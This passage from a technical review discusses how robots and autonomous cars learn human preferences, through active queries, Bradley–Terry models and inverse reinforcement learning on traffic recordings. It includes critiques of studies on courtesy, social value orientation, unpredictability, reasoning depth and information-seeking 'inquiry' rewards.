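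The other method that Bajgar and colleagues propose chooses demonstrations to learn how good the robot's decisions are. In each square, the robot's current choice may be at least as good as an alternative move, slightly worse or much worse. The method requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about which of these labels applies to each alternative. In a 10-by-10 grid with only two starting squares, a version that gave more weight to squares the robot would often visit made no serious mistakes after 50 requests, each for a single move. Methods for learning the whole reward did worse. When the robot could start anywhere in an 8-by-8 grid, the two new methods did about equally well, and an older rule based on the largest likely loss roughly matched them.

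Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests. With 64 squares, four moves, a discount of 0.9, $\beta=2$ and 90% confidence of being within 0.1 of the best possible reward, the limit is more than two trillion. The proof shows that the method can't get stuck forever the way the earlier one did in the jail. The experiments are a better guide to how many demonstrations a person would have to give.

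### Telling the person what to look at

People who demonstrate a task seldom pay attention to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright and well away from a laptop, but forget about the distance to other people. The robot then starts asking questions with a wrong belief about that distance. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) addresses this problem. Its robot works out from the demonstrations which features the person taught well and which poorly, and a language model identifies features irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then uses mutual information to choose its questions, so it asks about the poorly taught features, where most of the uncertainty is.

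The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on, and adjust the Bradley–Terry formula to match:

$$P(A\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_l\beta_l w_l\Phi_l(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l\beta_l w_l\Phi_l(A)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_l\beta_l w_l\Phi_l(B)\big)}$$

Here $\beta_l$ is the attention the person gives to feature $l$, and is zero for a feature they ignore. In the cup example, a hurried person who looks only at clearance will pick the slow path 73% of the time. A robot that assumes they also considered speed will conclude that they are probably careful. The adjusted formula prevents this mistake, but the answer then provides only 0.07 bits of information instead of 0.46, because it no longer shows how the person trades speed against clearance.

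In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil or a cup of coffee, and the simulated person had taught one or two of four relevant features poorly. The corrected starting belief raised the reward of the robot's chosen paths by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary mutual-information queries. The largest improvement in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Telling the person where to look helped less consistently. With one poorly taught feature, it helped at first, but performance then declined because the robot could not learn from the answers how to balance that feature against the others.

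Twelve people then tried the ordinary and the corrected belief, each with and without an explanation. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Correcting the belief and adding explanations each made the learned reward more accurate, and doing both worked better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though people did not clearly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

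Merker and colleagues told these participants what to want, such as keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop, and showed them three good paths first. They also gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. The study therefore measures how well people can convey an assigned preference when the robot has no errors in that list. People who are still making up their minds may find the questions harder.

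### Rewards with thousands of weights

All these robots learn a handful of weights. A neural network can represent a much more complicated reward, but even a small one has thousands of parameters. Describing the uncertainty about 5,000 parameters, including how they vary together, takes a table with 25 million entries. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026, Zhou and Biyik restrict the belief to 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. They first train the network briefly on a few answers and record how its parameters change. The main directions of change define a small space. After each new answer, they update the belief within this space using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a bell-shaped belief. The robot then draws 100 networks from this belief to estimate the mutual information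 of each possible question.

They compared this with four other ways to represent uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each method got 60 answers per task, in 12 repeated runs. The new method predicted preferences at least as well as the others and was about five times as fast as the usual approach of training five separate networks. Mutual information was the only criterion for choosing questions that never did worse than picking them at random, however the robot represented its uncertainty.

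The answers in the main tests came from a program that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. With answers from crowds of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the people. The more accurate rewards also didn't lead to clearly better behaviour, since robots trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well.

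### Answering a robot arm with yes or no

In *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, October 2026), a simulated arm with three to six links has to touch two of four discs at once, and only the simulated user knows which two. The arm previews a possible movement, chosen for its information gain, and the user says whether they are satisfied. The arm then updates its belief about which of the six possible pairs is correct, plans again and moves a little.

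The arm succeeded in 423 of 576 trials, or 73.4%, compared with 97.9% when the controller knew the targets from the start. But these successes are poor evidence that the arm learned what the user wanted. With six links it succeeded 78% of the time, while the pair of targets it considered most likely was correct in only 17% of trials, the same as guessing. Touching the wrong discs carried no penalty, so an arm that sprawled across the table could succeed without knowing its targets. Paterson and colleagues did not test an arm that ignored the answers, which would have shown how much the answers contributed. The simulated user's answers also came from the same formula the arm used to interpret them.

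### Asking compared with probing

In her thesis, Sadigh presents probing and preference queries as two ways to learn about a person's reward function. Choosing either a probe or a query by mutual information involves the same calculation. Answering a query takes time and attention, while a driver can react to a probing nudge without knowing that it was a test. However, the driver never agreed to the test and may find it frightening.

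The best measurements of the burden of answering questions compare it with that of giving demonstrations. On a standard workload questionnaire, people in Merker and colleagues' study rated the physical demand of answering questions with explanations at 3.8 on average. A separate group who guided a robot arm by hand rated theirs at 31.7. Leaving out physical demand, the average workload was 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering questions therefore takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but probably not much less thinking.

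Asking questions also requires someone who can answer. A car can question its own passenger before a journey, but it can't question a stranger driving in the next lane, and a distracted driver is especially unlikely to be able to say so. With such people, a robot has to rely on their behaviour, whether it only observes them or also acts to prompt a reaction.

A question doesn't change the traffic as a nudge does, and it can include behaviour that no robot should try in order to learn. Merker and colleagues showed their paths in simulation because carrying out arbitrary movements near people is unsafe. They point out that a robot that shows only acceptable behaviour can overrate the behaviour that people reject. A simulated pair of paths can include a near miss or a rare situation, or differ only in the feature the robot is unsure about. The robot can also ask about features directly, as in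 *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), which adds such questions to the comparisons.

What people say they prefer may not match what they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* and found that people wanted a car to drive significantly more defensively than they did themselves. They preferred the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than that. A car that copied its owner would therefore be too aggressive for that owner. A car that used people's stated preferences to predict other drivers would probably expect them to be more cautious than they are, and might pull into gaps they were about to close.

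The mismatch doesn't show that the stated preference is the true one. A passenger can't brake, and may want larger gaps for that reason alone, so the same person may have different preferences as a passenger and as a driver. A robot should learn from people in the role it has to serve or predict, which for a merging car means people who are driving.

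## What recorded traffic shows about drivers' concern for others

Several research groups have used recorded traffic to study how much drivers care about one another. They usually use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fit two rewards to the same recordings, one with an extra social feature. They then test which reward better predicts the behaviour of drivers left out of the fitting.

### Courtesy

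Better planning had created a new problem by 2018. Cars that could foresee how people would react to them had started cutting people off and inching into intersections to go first. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed penalising a robot car for the inconvenience it causes, which they defined as

$$\max\big\{0,\;C_H(u_R)-C_H^{\text{default}}\big\}$$

Here $C_H(u_R)$ is the other driver's total cost if the robot follows plan $u_R$, including things like lost speed and closeness to other cars. $C_H^{\text{default}}$ is the same driver's cost in some default situation. The robot gets no credit for leaving the other driver better off than the default, because people mind losses more than they value gains.

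The default could be a road without the robot car, a robot car that does whatever helps the human driver most, or a robot car that carries on as before. The choice can affect who goes first. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right as a robot car approaches from the left. If the default is that the robot car carries on, the person would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot car goes first and still counts as courteous. With either of the other defaults, the robot car slows down and lets the person turn.

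To find out whether people are courteous in this sense, Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public set of US freeway recordings. They fitted the rewards to 100 of them and tested on the other 53. The baseline reward covered speed, smoothness, distance to the target lane and distance from other cars. Adding courtesy brought the simulated lane changes closer to the real ones and left a larger gap for the driver behind. They show this improvement in graphs without giving an average, so it is hard to compare with later results.

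Adding courtesy to the model cut the fitted weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by about the same factor. Changes this large suggest that very different combinations of weights fit the recordings almost equally well. If so, the weight on courtesy is weak evidence of how much drivers care about others. The recordings also can't show which default people have in mind, because in an ordinary lane change the driver behind just wants to keep going, which makes all three defaults the same.

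### Weighing one's own reward against another's

The courtesy term only penalises harm. *Social value orientation*, a measure from social psychology, also covers people who value another person's gains and people who want to come out ahead. It describes a person by an angle $\varphi$:

$$U=\cos(\varphi)\,r_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

An angle can describe how people weigh their own reward against another person's. At 0° they care only about their own, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. At −45° they are competitive and want to do better than the other person. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) notes that psychologists class roughly half of people as prosocial (near 45°) and about 40% as individualistic (near 0°).

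They first used IRL to learn drivers' rewards from NGSIM. For each possible angle, they then computed how the two drivers in a merge would move if each did what was best given the other's actions. The closer the predicted path is to the real one, the more probable the angle. The estimate can change as the merge unfolds.

The test used 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic. In the baseline, each driver plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. With the baseline's squared position error scaled to 1, a model of two selfish drivers who react to each other has an error of 0.947. Giving each driver the fixed angle that best suits the merge lowers the error to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge lowers it to 0.753.

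The reported 25% fall in error compares the last model with the baseline. Compared with the model of two selfish drivers, the fall is about 20%, so most of the improvement comes from the angle. These errors are squared, so a 25% fall means that the predicted positions were typically about 13% closer to the real ones.

The angle is probably closer to a description of what a driver is doing at that moment than a measure of a stable trait. In one merge, a driver looks selfish while refusing to make room, prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and selfish again once the other car is in. Personality doesn't change that quickly. The angle is still useful to a car that has to predict what the driver will do next.

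The estimate also depends on knowing how much an action inconveniences the driver. Suppose that letting a car in inconveniences the driver by 1 unit and benefits the other person by 2 units. The driver makes room if $2\sin\varphi$ exceeds $\cos\varphi$, or when the angle is above 27°. If the queue ahead has stopped, the inconvenience might be only 0.5 units, and anyone above 14° would make room. An analyst who still assumed 1 unit would mistake a mildly considerate driver for a more generous one.

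This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers they merge in front of. The difference is statistically clear, but a merging driver is running out of road. If the learned reward understates how badly that driver needs to merge, pushing in will show up in the model as a wish to beat other people.

### Keeping away from unpredictable cars

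Courtesy and social value orientation both concern another driver's interests. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, 2023) tests a feature based on a driver's own uncertainty about others. It uses a neural network to predict the paths of cars on a highway and measures how far each neighbouring car strays from the path predicted 0.2 seconds earlier. The average distance, $z$, is the car's unpredictability.

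Their baseline reward already penalised driving close behind another car at speed, with a penalty of $\exp(-d^2/t^2v^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to that car, $v$ the driver's own speed and $t$ a constant. The new feature is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2-c\,z^2}{t^2v^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is another constant. An unpredictable car therefore counts as closer than it really is. A similar feature covers the car behind in the target lane.

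Samavi and colleagues fitted both rewards to 917 lane changes from Interstate 80, US Highway 101 and German motorways, and tested them on another 163. The new features reduced the average error in all seven groups of test recordings, by 1% to 14%. Overall, the error fell by 5.86%, or roughly 0.3 metres from an average of 4.4 metres. The reduction was largest on Highway 101, at 8% to 14%, and only 1% to 4% on Interstate 80.

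The researchers wrote each feature as a penalty and did not allow negative weights, so the fitted model could keep its distance from unpredictable cars or ignore them, but could not move towards them. The improvement is therefore some evidence that drivers keep away from unpredictable cars rather than ignore them. It is no evidence about whether drivers also act to reduce their uncertainty, which Li and colleagues' "inquiry" feature is meant to capture.

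$z$ is also not the kind of uncertainty that makes probing useful. A car that has held a steady speed for ten seconds has a $z$ near zero, but its steady speed doesn't show whether its driver would make room, which is what a probing driver would want to test.

The feature also lets the model change how danger depends on speed, which may explain some of the improvement. The new penalty equals the old one multiplied by $\exp(c\,z^2/t^2v^2)$, and this factor grows as the driver slows down, even if every neighbour is equally predictable. To check this, one could give each car another car's unpredictability score and refit the model. If predictions improved just as much, unpredictability would not be the reason. Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra freedom could explain the better fit, and that erratic driving was rare in their recordings.

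An earlier version of the feature gave weaker results. *Accounting for Unpredictability in Autonomous Driving Behaviour* (Samavi, 2021) assumes that drivers want to keep more distance from a car the more unpredictable it is. When the thesis divided the recordings into 24 groups by road, congestion and lane, the weight on this feature fell to zero in 12 of them. It also fell to zero for Interstate 80 as a whole. The thesis reports an average improvement of 6.8%, which excludes the 12 groups with no effect. Including them would reduce the average to a little under 4%. Both averages are for lane changes the model had learned from. On 19 new lane changes from both roads, the improvement was 4%.

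### How far people think about each other's thinking

A driver who keeps going while another car merges may not care much about safety, or may care but expect the other driver to back off. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the driver reasons about other people. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) estimated drivers' depth of reasoning together with the reward. They used the kind of levels described earlier, in which each driver assumes the other reasons one level less deeply. At the lowest level, a driver treats other cars as if they were standing still.

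The algorithm looks for the reward weights $\omega$ that maximise

$$\sum_{\xi}\sum_{k}P(k\mid\xi,\omega)\,\log P(\xi\mid\omega,k)$$

where $\xi$ is a recorded merge and $k$ is the pair of levels at which the two drivers reason. It starts with a guess at the weights and uses Bayes' rule to work out which levels would best explain each driver's actions. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded merges more likely, giving the most probable levels the most influence, and repeats both steps.

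Tian and colleagues fitted the model to 30 forced merges from INTERACTION, another set of traffic recordings, and tested it on 15 more. They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same reward features. The first assumes all drivers reason at the same level. The second treats one driver as the leader and the other as the follower, and assumes each knows the other's path in advance.

| Method | Average error in path | Correct on who yields |
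|---|---|---|
| Levels estimated with the reward | 10.86 | 93% |
| Same level for everyone | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The test set is small. If each merge counts once, 93% and 73% are 14 and 11 correct out of 15. The difference in path error is more convincing because it is large and in the same direction.

The fitted rewards also differed. When the drivers' levels of reasoning were estimated, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with the right of way cared mostly about progress and comfort. When everyone was assumed to reason at the same level, both drivers seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. When one driver was modelled as a leader and the other as a follower, the result for the driver with the right of way depended on where the algorithm started. In some runs this driver seemed to care most about safety, and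 in others about progress. So the same recordings and features can make a driver look careful or pushy, depending on how the researchers assume drivers reason.

This also weakens the evidence for courtesy, because Sun and colleagues used the leader-and-follower method. Nobody has shown that they would still find a weight on courtesy if they also estimated the drivers' levels.

### Why a better fit does not reveal the motive

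Tian and colleagues' model predicted yielding well without any feature for the other driver's interests. Its drivers yield because a crash would be bad for themselves. This shows that self-interest can explain much considerate behaviour, but it doesn't show that real drivers are selfish, since the researchers did not try adding courtesy to the model.

A lane change shows the problem. Cutting in close makes the driver behind brake and risks a rear-end collision that would hurt the driver who cut in. Suppose a driver who leaves a larger gap loses 1 unit of time, saves the driver behind 2 units of inconvenience, and reduces their own risk by 1.5 units. A driver who cares nothing for others gains a net 0.5 units from the larger gap and, under the noisily rational model, chooses it 62% of the time.

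An analyst whose model leaves out the risk from behind would have to explain the same 62% with courtesy. The equation is then $-1+2w=0.5$, which gives a courtesy weight of 0.75. The analyst would conclude that drivers value other people's convenience at three-quarters of their own, when these drivers don't value it at all. Testing the model on other drivers would not expose the mistake, because they would leave larger gaps for the same selfish reason.

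The baseline in the courtesy study included distance from other cars, but not how fast the gap was closing. Siebinga and colleagues found that distance alone is a poor measure of danger in lane changes. Adding the other driver's cost to the model could therefore have improved its predictions partly by making up for a poor measure of the driver's own risk.

Better evidence would come from situations where consideration and self-protection lead to different behaviour. In a traffic jam, a driver who lets a car out of a side street loses a few seconds and protects nobody from a crash. Even then, the driver might be acting out of habit or because a passenger is watching.

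The courtesy, social value orientation and unpredictability results also all rely on NGSIM, whose reports on the two freeways date from 2006 and 2007. Anything unusual about those roads, or an error in how the cameras tracked cars, could affect all three results.

### When the demonstrators differ

Sun and colleagues, and Samavi and colleagues, each fitted a single reward to many drivers, as though all the drivers wanted the same things. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis from TU Delft, examines what can happen when drivers want different things. It uses simulated drivers instead of recorded traffic because recordings have no reliable label for what each driver intended. The demonstrations came in equal parts from selfish, prosocial and altruistic drivers.

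Koev fitted a single reward to this mixture with IQ-Learn, a version of IRL that derives the reward from an estimate of how good each action is in the long run. In a small grid world, the resulting car stopped before the intersection and never crossed, even with no traffic. In a more realistic intersection simulator, fitting the same mixture produced a hesitant car that most resembled the prosocial drivers. A researcher who saw only the fitted reward could have drawn opposite conclusions about the same population.

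Koev's remedy is to let the designer choose. The designer picks a target angle $\alpha$, much like the one in social value orientation, and the algorithm adds a penalty for departing from it:

$$\big(r-\lambda[\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{own}}+\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{social}}]\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the fitted reward, $r_{\text{own}}$ rewards the car's own progress, and $r_{\text{social}}$ rewards yielding and penalises making others brake. The car still learns how to drive from all the demonstrations. The results below are from the intersection simulator.

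| Target angle | Collided | Reached its destination | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 0° (selfish) | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° (prosocial) | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The target changes how the car behaves, but none of these cars is fit for a road. The prosocial car arrived nearly twice as often as the baseline but also collided more often. The altruistic car avoided most collisions by hardly moving. The demonstrators were bad drivers too, colliding in 25% to 29% of runs. The thesis therefore shows that a designer can select a social style from mixed data, but not that doing so improves predictions of real people.

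### Drivers' habits as a standard for robots

Knowing exactly what drivers want would not settle how a robot car should drive. Sun and colleagues warn that IRL may produce a good model of human drivers but not the objective a car should optimise. They suggest making robot cars more courteous than human drivers, especially when nobody is on board. Many passengers might welcome this, since the people Basu and colleagues studied wanted a car to drive more defensively than they did.

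Schwarting and colleagues argue for copying people because others find familiar behaviour easier to anticipate. They cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving autonomous cars, which found that in 57% of them a human driver had run into the back of the autonomous car, often because it did something unexpected. But a car that copied the merging drivers in their own data would become more competitive whenever it merged. It could be predictable without doing this, since a car that always leaves a large gap is also easy to anticipate once people are used to it.

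Tian and colleagues interpret their results as showing that drivers with the right of way leave safety to the drivers without it. This habit works only because the other drivers compensate for it. If a robot car copied it and met someone who wrongly believed that they had the right of way, each would leave safety to the other.

Cars that are too considerate could also cause problems. Koev warns that selfish drivers might exploit a fleet of cars that always yield, and that ideas of acceptable driving differ between places. The NGSIM recordings can't show how often drivers would exploit such cars, because the recorded drivers were dealing only with other people.

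## Learning an information-seeking reward from human demonstrations

Drivers may keep away from unpredictable cars without trying to find out what those cars' drivers want. To test whether drivers do seek this information, Li and colleagues added a reward for finding out about the other driver, which they call "inquiry", and estimated its weight from recorded lane changes. Chen and colleagues also used human driving in 2018, but they set the size of the information bonus themselves and learned from a careful driver which moves should earn it.

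### Who reasons about whom

Suppose a driver wants to move into a lane where another car is coming up alongside. The other driver's reaction depends on how they interpret the first car's movements, so Li and colleagues model the lane change in layers.

Level 0, the innermost layer, is a simplified picture of the lane-changer as someone who expects the other car to hold its speed. The other driver, at level 1, uses this picture to interpret what the lane-changer does. Someone who badly wants to change lanes is more likely to drift towards the line, so a driver who sees a drift uses Bayes' rule to raise their estimate of that desire. The real lane-changer, at level 2, anticipates how the other driver will interpret a movement and react to it, and chooses movements accordingly. Li and colleagues stop at level 2 because experiments rarely find people who reason at level 3. They assume every lane-changer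 reasons at level 2, which could affect the reward they learn, since Tian and colleagues recovered quite different rewards when they changed their assumptions about drivers' depth of reasoning.

The model also needs a way for the other driver's belief about the lane-changer to affect their driving, because the actual gap to the car in front doesn't depend on that belief. Li and colleagues therefore imagine the lane-changer already in the target lane and average the real and imagined gaps, weighted by how likely the driver thinks the lane change is. If the car in front is 3 seconds ahead and the imagined car would be 1 second ahead, a driver who thinks the lane change is 50% likely reacts as though the gap were 2 seconds. At 90%, the gap shrinks to 1.2 seconds. A driver who cares about gaps will brake before anyone has crossed the line, while one who doesn't may accelerate to shut the lane-changer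 out. The purpose of inquiry is to find out how much the other driver cares about gaps.

### Four social terms

The lane-changer's reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$R=w_{\text{self}}R_{\text{self}}+w_{\text{pride}}R_{\text{pride}}+w_{\text{inquiry}}R_{\text{inquiry}}+w_{\text{other}}R_{\text{other}}$$

$R_{\text{self}}$ covers the driver's own speed, comfort, safety and need to change lanes, averaged over the other driver's likely reactions. $R_{\text{other}}$, or "beneficence", represents concern for how things turn out for the other driver. "Pride" and inquiry are the features described earlier for making one's own wish clear and for finding out how much the other driver cares about gaps. Inquiry multiplies the expected information gain, $I$, by a factor for the situation:

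$$R_{\text{inquiry}}=e^{C}I,\qquad C=C_{\text{incentive}}\,(C_{\text{follow}}-C_{\text{lateral}})$$

$C_{\text{follow}}$ scores how safe the gaps in the target lane would be, and $C_{\text{lateral}}$ scores how safely the driver could get past the other car and into that lane. A driver who is almost sure of getting across has less need to find out what the other driver intends. $C_{\text{incentive}}$ is the speed the driver expects in the current lane divided by the speed expected in the target lane, capped at 1.

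Li and colleagues reason that a driver who is desperate to change lanes pays less attention to other drivers. If the two safety scores differ by 0.6, the factor is 1.8 when both lanes are equally fast, but 1.35 when the new lane would double the driver's speed. A planner that valued information by its consequences would often do the opposite, because knowing whether the other driver will yield matters more when there is more to gain from changing lanes.

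They also class inquiry as altruism, together with beneficence. The label doesn't affect the fit, but it is odd, because a driver who tests whether a gap will open may only want to move into it.

### What the terms add to the predictions

The data came from NGSIM, the set of US freeway recordings used in the courtesy research. Li and colleagues selected lane changes with complete recordings and good interaction between the two cars. They analysed 24 mandatory ones, which the driver had to make to stay on course, and 16 discretionary ones. They used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fit separate weights to each lane change, which took about two and a half hours of computing.

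Li and colleagues measured error leniently, counting only the closest of the model's three most probable trajectories for the next three seconds. The error is the distance between that trajectory and the car's actual final position. The table gives the average error in metres on scenes they left out of the fitting.

| Model | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 1.463 | 1.068 |
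| Without inquiry | 1.574 | 1.123 |
| Without expression ("pride") | 1.589 | 1.057 |
| Inquiry without the factor for the situation | 1.526 | 1.057 |
| Inquiry replaced by a cruder measure of how much reactions differ | 1.496 | 1.039 |
| Neither inquiry nor expression | 1.715 | 1.132 |

For mandatory lane changes, the two communication terms together reduced the error by 15%. The 20% reduction that Li and colleagues report in their abstract is for the scenes used for fitting.

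One lane change on US Highway 101 shows how inquiry can alter a prediction. A driver going at 22 metres per second slowed down to prepare for changing lanes. The model without communication terms predicted that the driver would stay in lane and speed up. Without its inquiry term, the full model's reward is also slightly higher for staying in lane, by 0.09 units. But inquiry adds 1.78 units for slowing down and only 0.91 for staying in lane, because the reactions of different kinds of driver would vary more if the car slowed down. This makes slowing down about 2.2 times as probable as staying in lane. During this lane change, the full model's predictions were up to 6 metres closer to what the driver did than the other model's.

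The average effects are smaller. Removing inquiry raised the error in mandatory lane changes by 11 centimetres. Information gain itself accounted for less than half of that, because inquiry without the situation factor lowered the error by only 5 centimetres. In discretionary lane changes, the factor slightly increased the error.

The results also don't depend much on the exact formula for information. The cruder measure uses only the largest difference between the reactions of drivers with neighbouring preferences. It achieved about 70% of inquiry's improvement in mandatory lane changes and did better than inquiry in discretionary ones, although it led to a simulated collision in one lane change.

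Li and colleagues conclude that inquiry matters more than expression. This holds for discretionary lane changes, where removing expression reduced the test error by a centimetre. It is unclear which matters more in mandatory lane changes, because removing expression raised the error slightly more on the test scenes, while removing inquiry raised it slightly more on the scenes used for fitting.

The assumption about what drivers believed beforehand, which recordings don't show, made a bigger difference than either term. The mandatory results assume that each driver initially considers every possible preference of the other equally likely. When Li and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped belief instead, the error rose to 1.633 metres, which is worse than leaving out inquiry.

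### A useful feature with an average weight of zero

The fitted weights on inquiry, which should be mostly positive if drivers like finding out about one another, averaged −0.006 in mandatory lane changes and −0.026 in discretionary ones. They varied so much between drivers that neither average can be distinguished from zero. The weights on expression were clearly negative on average, at −0.141 and −0.184, and only two of the 16 discretionary lane-changers had a positive one. Li and colleagues infer that people generally prefer not to signal clearly when they change lanes.

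A feature with an average weight of zero can still improve predictions if each driver has their own weight. In the earlier example, nudging gains 0.39 bits more than keeping lane but loses 0.3 units of task value. Suppose half of drivers have an information weight of 3 and the other half −3. The first group nudges 70% of the time and the second 19%. Overall, drivers nudge 45% of the time, so an analyst who fitted one reward to everybody would estimate a weight of 0.2. With separate weights, the analyst could predict each group accurately.

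Caution is a more natural explanation for the negative weights than a desire to avoid information, since it is hard to see why a driver would sacrifice anything to stay ignorant. Movements that provoke revealing reactions also bring the cars close together, and cautious drivers may avoid them for that reason. The positive weights may mean that some drivers seek information, but they could also belong to drivers who don't mind getting close. The model has other features for safety, but if they measure danger imperfectly, the inquiry weight could reflect how drivers respond to the danger those features miss.

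Li and colleagues argue that inquiry is the more important preference because its weights have a larger mean and variance than those on expression. But the means are −0.006 for inquiry and −0.141 for expression, so inquiry's is larger only because it is less negative. The variance is better evidence that drivers differ, though each set of weights comes from a single lane change. One driver may have had a wide gap while another had a lorry approaching fast. Researchers would have to fit the same people's weights on several occasions to show that the differences come from the drivers rather than the traffic.

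### Test scenes that overlap the training scenes

The lane changes typically lasted about 15 seconds. Li and colleagues cut each into 50 three-second scenes, then used 35 to fit the weights and 15 to test them. The scenes must overlap heavily to fit into that time. If they are evenly spaced, they start about a quarter of a second apart, and each shares more than 90% of its length with the next.

The procedure comes from *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Huang, Wu and Lv chose their test scenes at random. If Li and colleagues did the same, about nine in ten of their test scenes came directly before or after a scene used to fit the model, so the model would already have learned from most of what the drivers did in the test.

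This may explain why the error rose so little between fitting and testing, from 1.400 to 1.463 metres in mandatory lane changes. Li and colleagues take the small rise as a sign that the model generalises well. Huang and colleagues had about a minute of driving per person, so their scenes overlapped less, and their error rose from 1.572 to 2.066 metres. They also predicted five seconds ahead instead of three, which could account for part of the difference.

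The overlap also leaves little data for each driver. Fifteen seconds contain only five separate three-second stretches, and the model has about a dozen adjustable weights for the lane-changer. With that many weights, almost any extra feature that varies between trajectories might improve the fit, and overlapping test scenes are unlikely to reveal the overfitting.

Testing a reward on drivers it wasn't fitted to would be more demanding. Huang and colleagues fitted one reward to 20 drivers and tested it on 100, at least 80 of whom were new to it. The average error was 2.681 metres, compared with 2.066 when each driver had a separate reward. Removing their one social feature, the braking a manoeuvre forces on others, raised the error to 3.410 metres with the shared reward but only to 2.199 with separate rewards. This is decent evidence that drivers in general behave as though they mind making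 others brake. An inquiry feature would probably help little in the same test, because a shared reward can't use a preference that averages out to zero across drivers.

### What ten drivers reported

Li and colleagues also tested whether their quantities correspond to anything drivers notice. Ten people, in five pairs, used two linked driving simulators to act out merges modelled on the recordings. After each merge, the drivers rated how clearly they had expressed their intentions, how well they had understood the other driver, how much they trusted that driver, and whether the other driver had shown road rage.

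The researchers compared the first two ratings with the model's values for expression and for "prejudice", their name for how much a driver's beliefs about the other driver should change. They did not ask whether anyone had tried to find something out, so the questionnaire provides no evidence about inquiry.

Even for the quantities it did cover, the evidence is weak. Drivers felt they had expressed themselves more clearly when the model's value for expression was higher, but only in merges where that value was low to begin with ($p=0.07$). A further analysis of those merges gave a stronger result ($p=0.016$), but Li and colleagues seem to have chosen the cutoff between low and high after seeing the data. The model's value for prejudice explained 12% of the variation in how well drivers felt they had understood each other ($p=0.08$). Li and colleagues call these correlations significant,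 although 0.07 and 0.08 are both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Learning where probing is acceptable

Chen and colleagues did not try to estimate what information is worth to anyone. Their planner starts with the POMDP-lite bonus, which pays the robot for the expected change in its belief, and multiplies it by a number learned from an expert's driving:

$$p(x,a)=\frac{0.05+n(x,a)}{5.05+n(x,a)}$$

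Here $n(x,a)$ is the number of times the expert took action $a$ in situation $x$. Chen and colleagues call the result a safe probability. This probability starts near zero, so the robot treats every action as unsafe until it has seen the expert take it.

| Times the expert made the move | Multiplier on the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.80 |

In the earlier example, a nudge at even odds changes the robot's belief by 0.70 on average. With $\lambda=1$, the bonus for nudging would be 0.007 if the expert had never nudged in that situation, and 0.35 after five demonstrations. If the nudge lowered the task reward by 0.2, the robot would nudge only in the second case.

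The multiplier applies only to the bonus, so the robot may still make a move the expert never made if the task reward alone justifies it.

To collect the data, Chen and colleagues had ten people aged 22 to 30 drive through lane switches, intersections and merges in a simulator. Each drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, giving 160 recorded interactions. An experimenter, who was told to drive carefully, drove the other car. The robot learned how each type of driver reacts from the participants' driving, and the counts for the formula came from the experimenter's.

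The participants' data also support the idea that drivers respond to a robot's actions. A model that ignored what the two cars had just done predicted the participants' acceleration badly. Including the last two steps removed most of the avoidable error, and adding earlier steps hardly helped.

The multiplier falls short of measuring safety, however, because it counts how often the expert made a move but not how often the expert was in the same situation and did something else. A nudge scores 0.50 whether the expert nudged on five occasions out of five or five out of a thousand. A safe move that the expert had no reason to make scores 0.01.

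The situations are also very broad, because the planner sorts each distance and speed into just three ranges. The top speed range includes everything above 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour), so a move the expert demonstrated in slow town traffic would earn the same bonus at motorway speed if the distances fell into the same ranges.

### Fewer near-misses

Chen and colleagues ran the planner 200 times in each of six simulated scenarios. In three, the robot car had enough distance or a low enough speed to probe safely. In the other three, it was close to the other car and going fast. They counted a near-miss whenever the cars would have collided within one second at their current speeds. For comparison, they cite a 1972 report that suggested a near-miss rate of 0.35 in daily traffic at an urban intersection.

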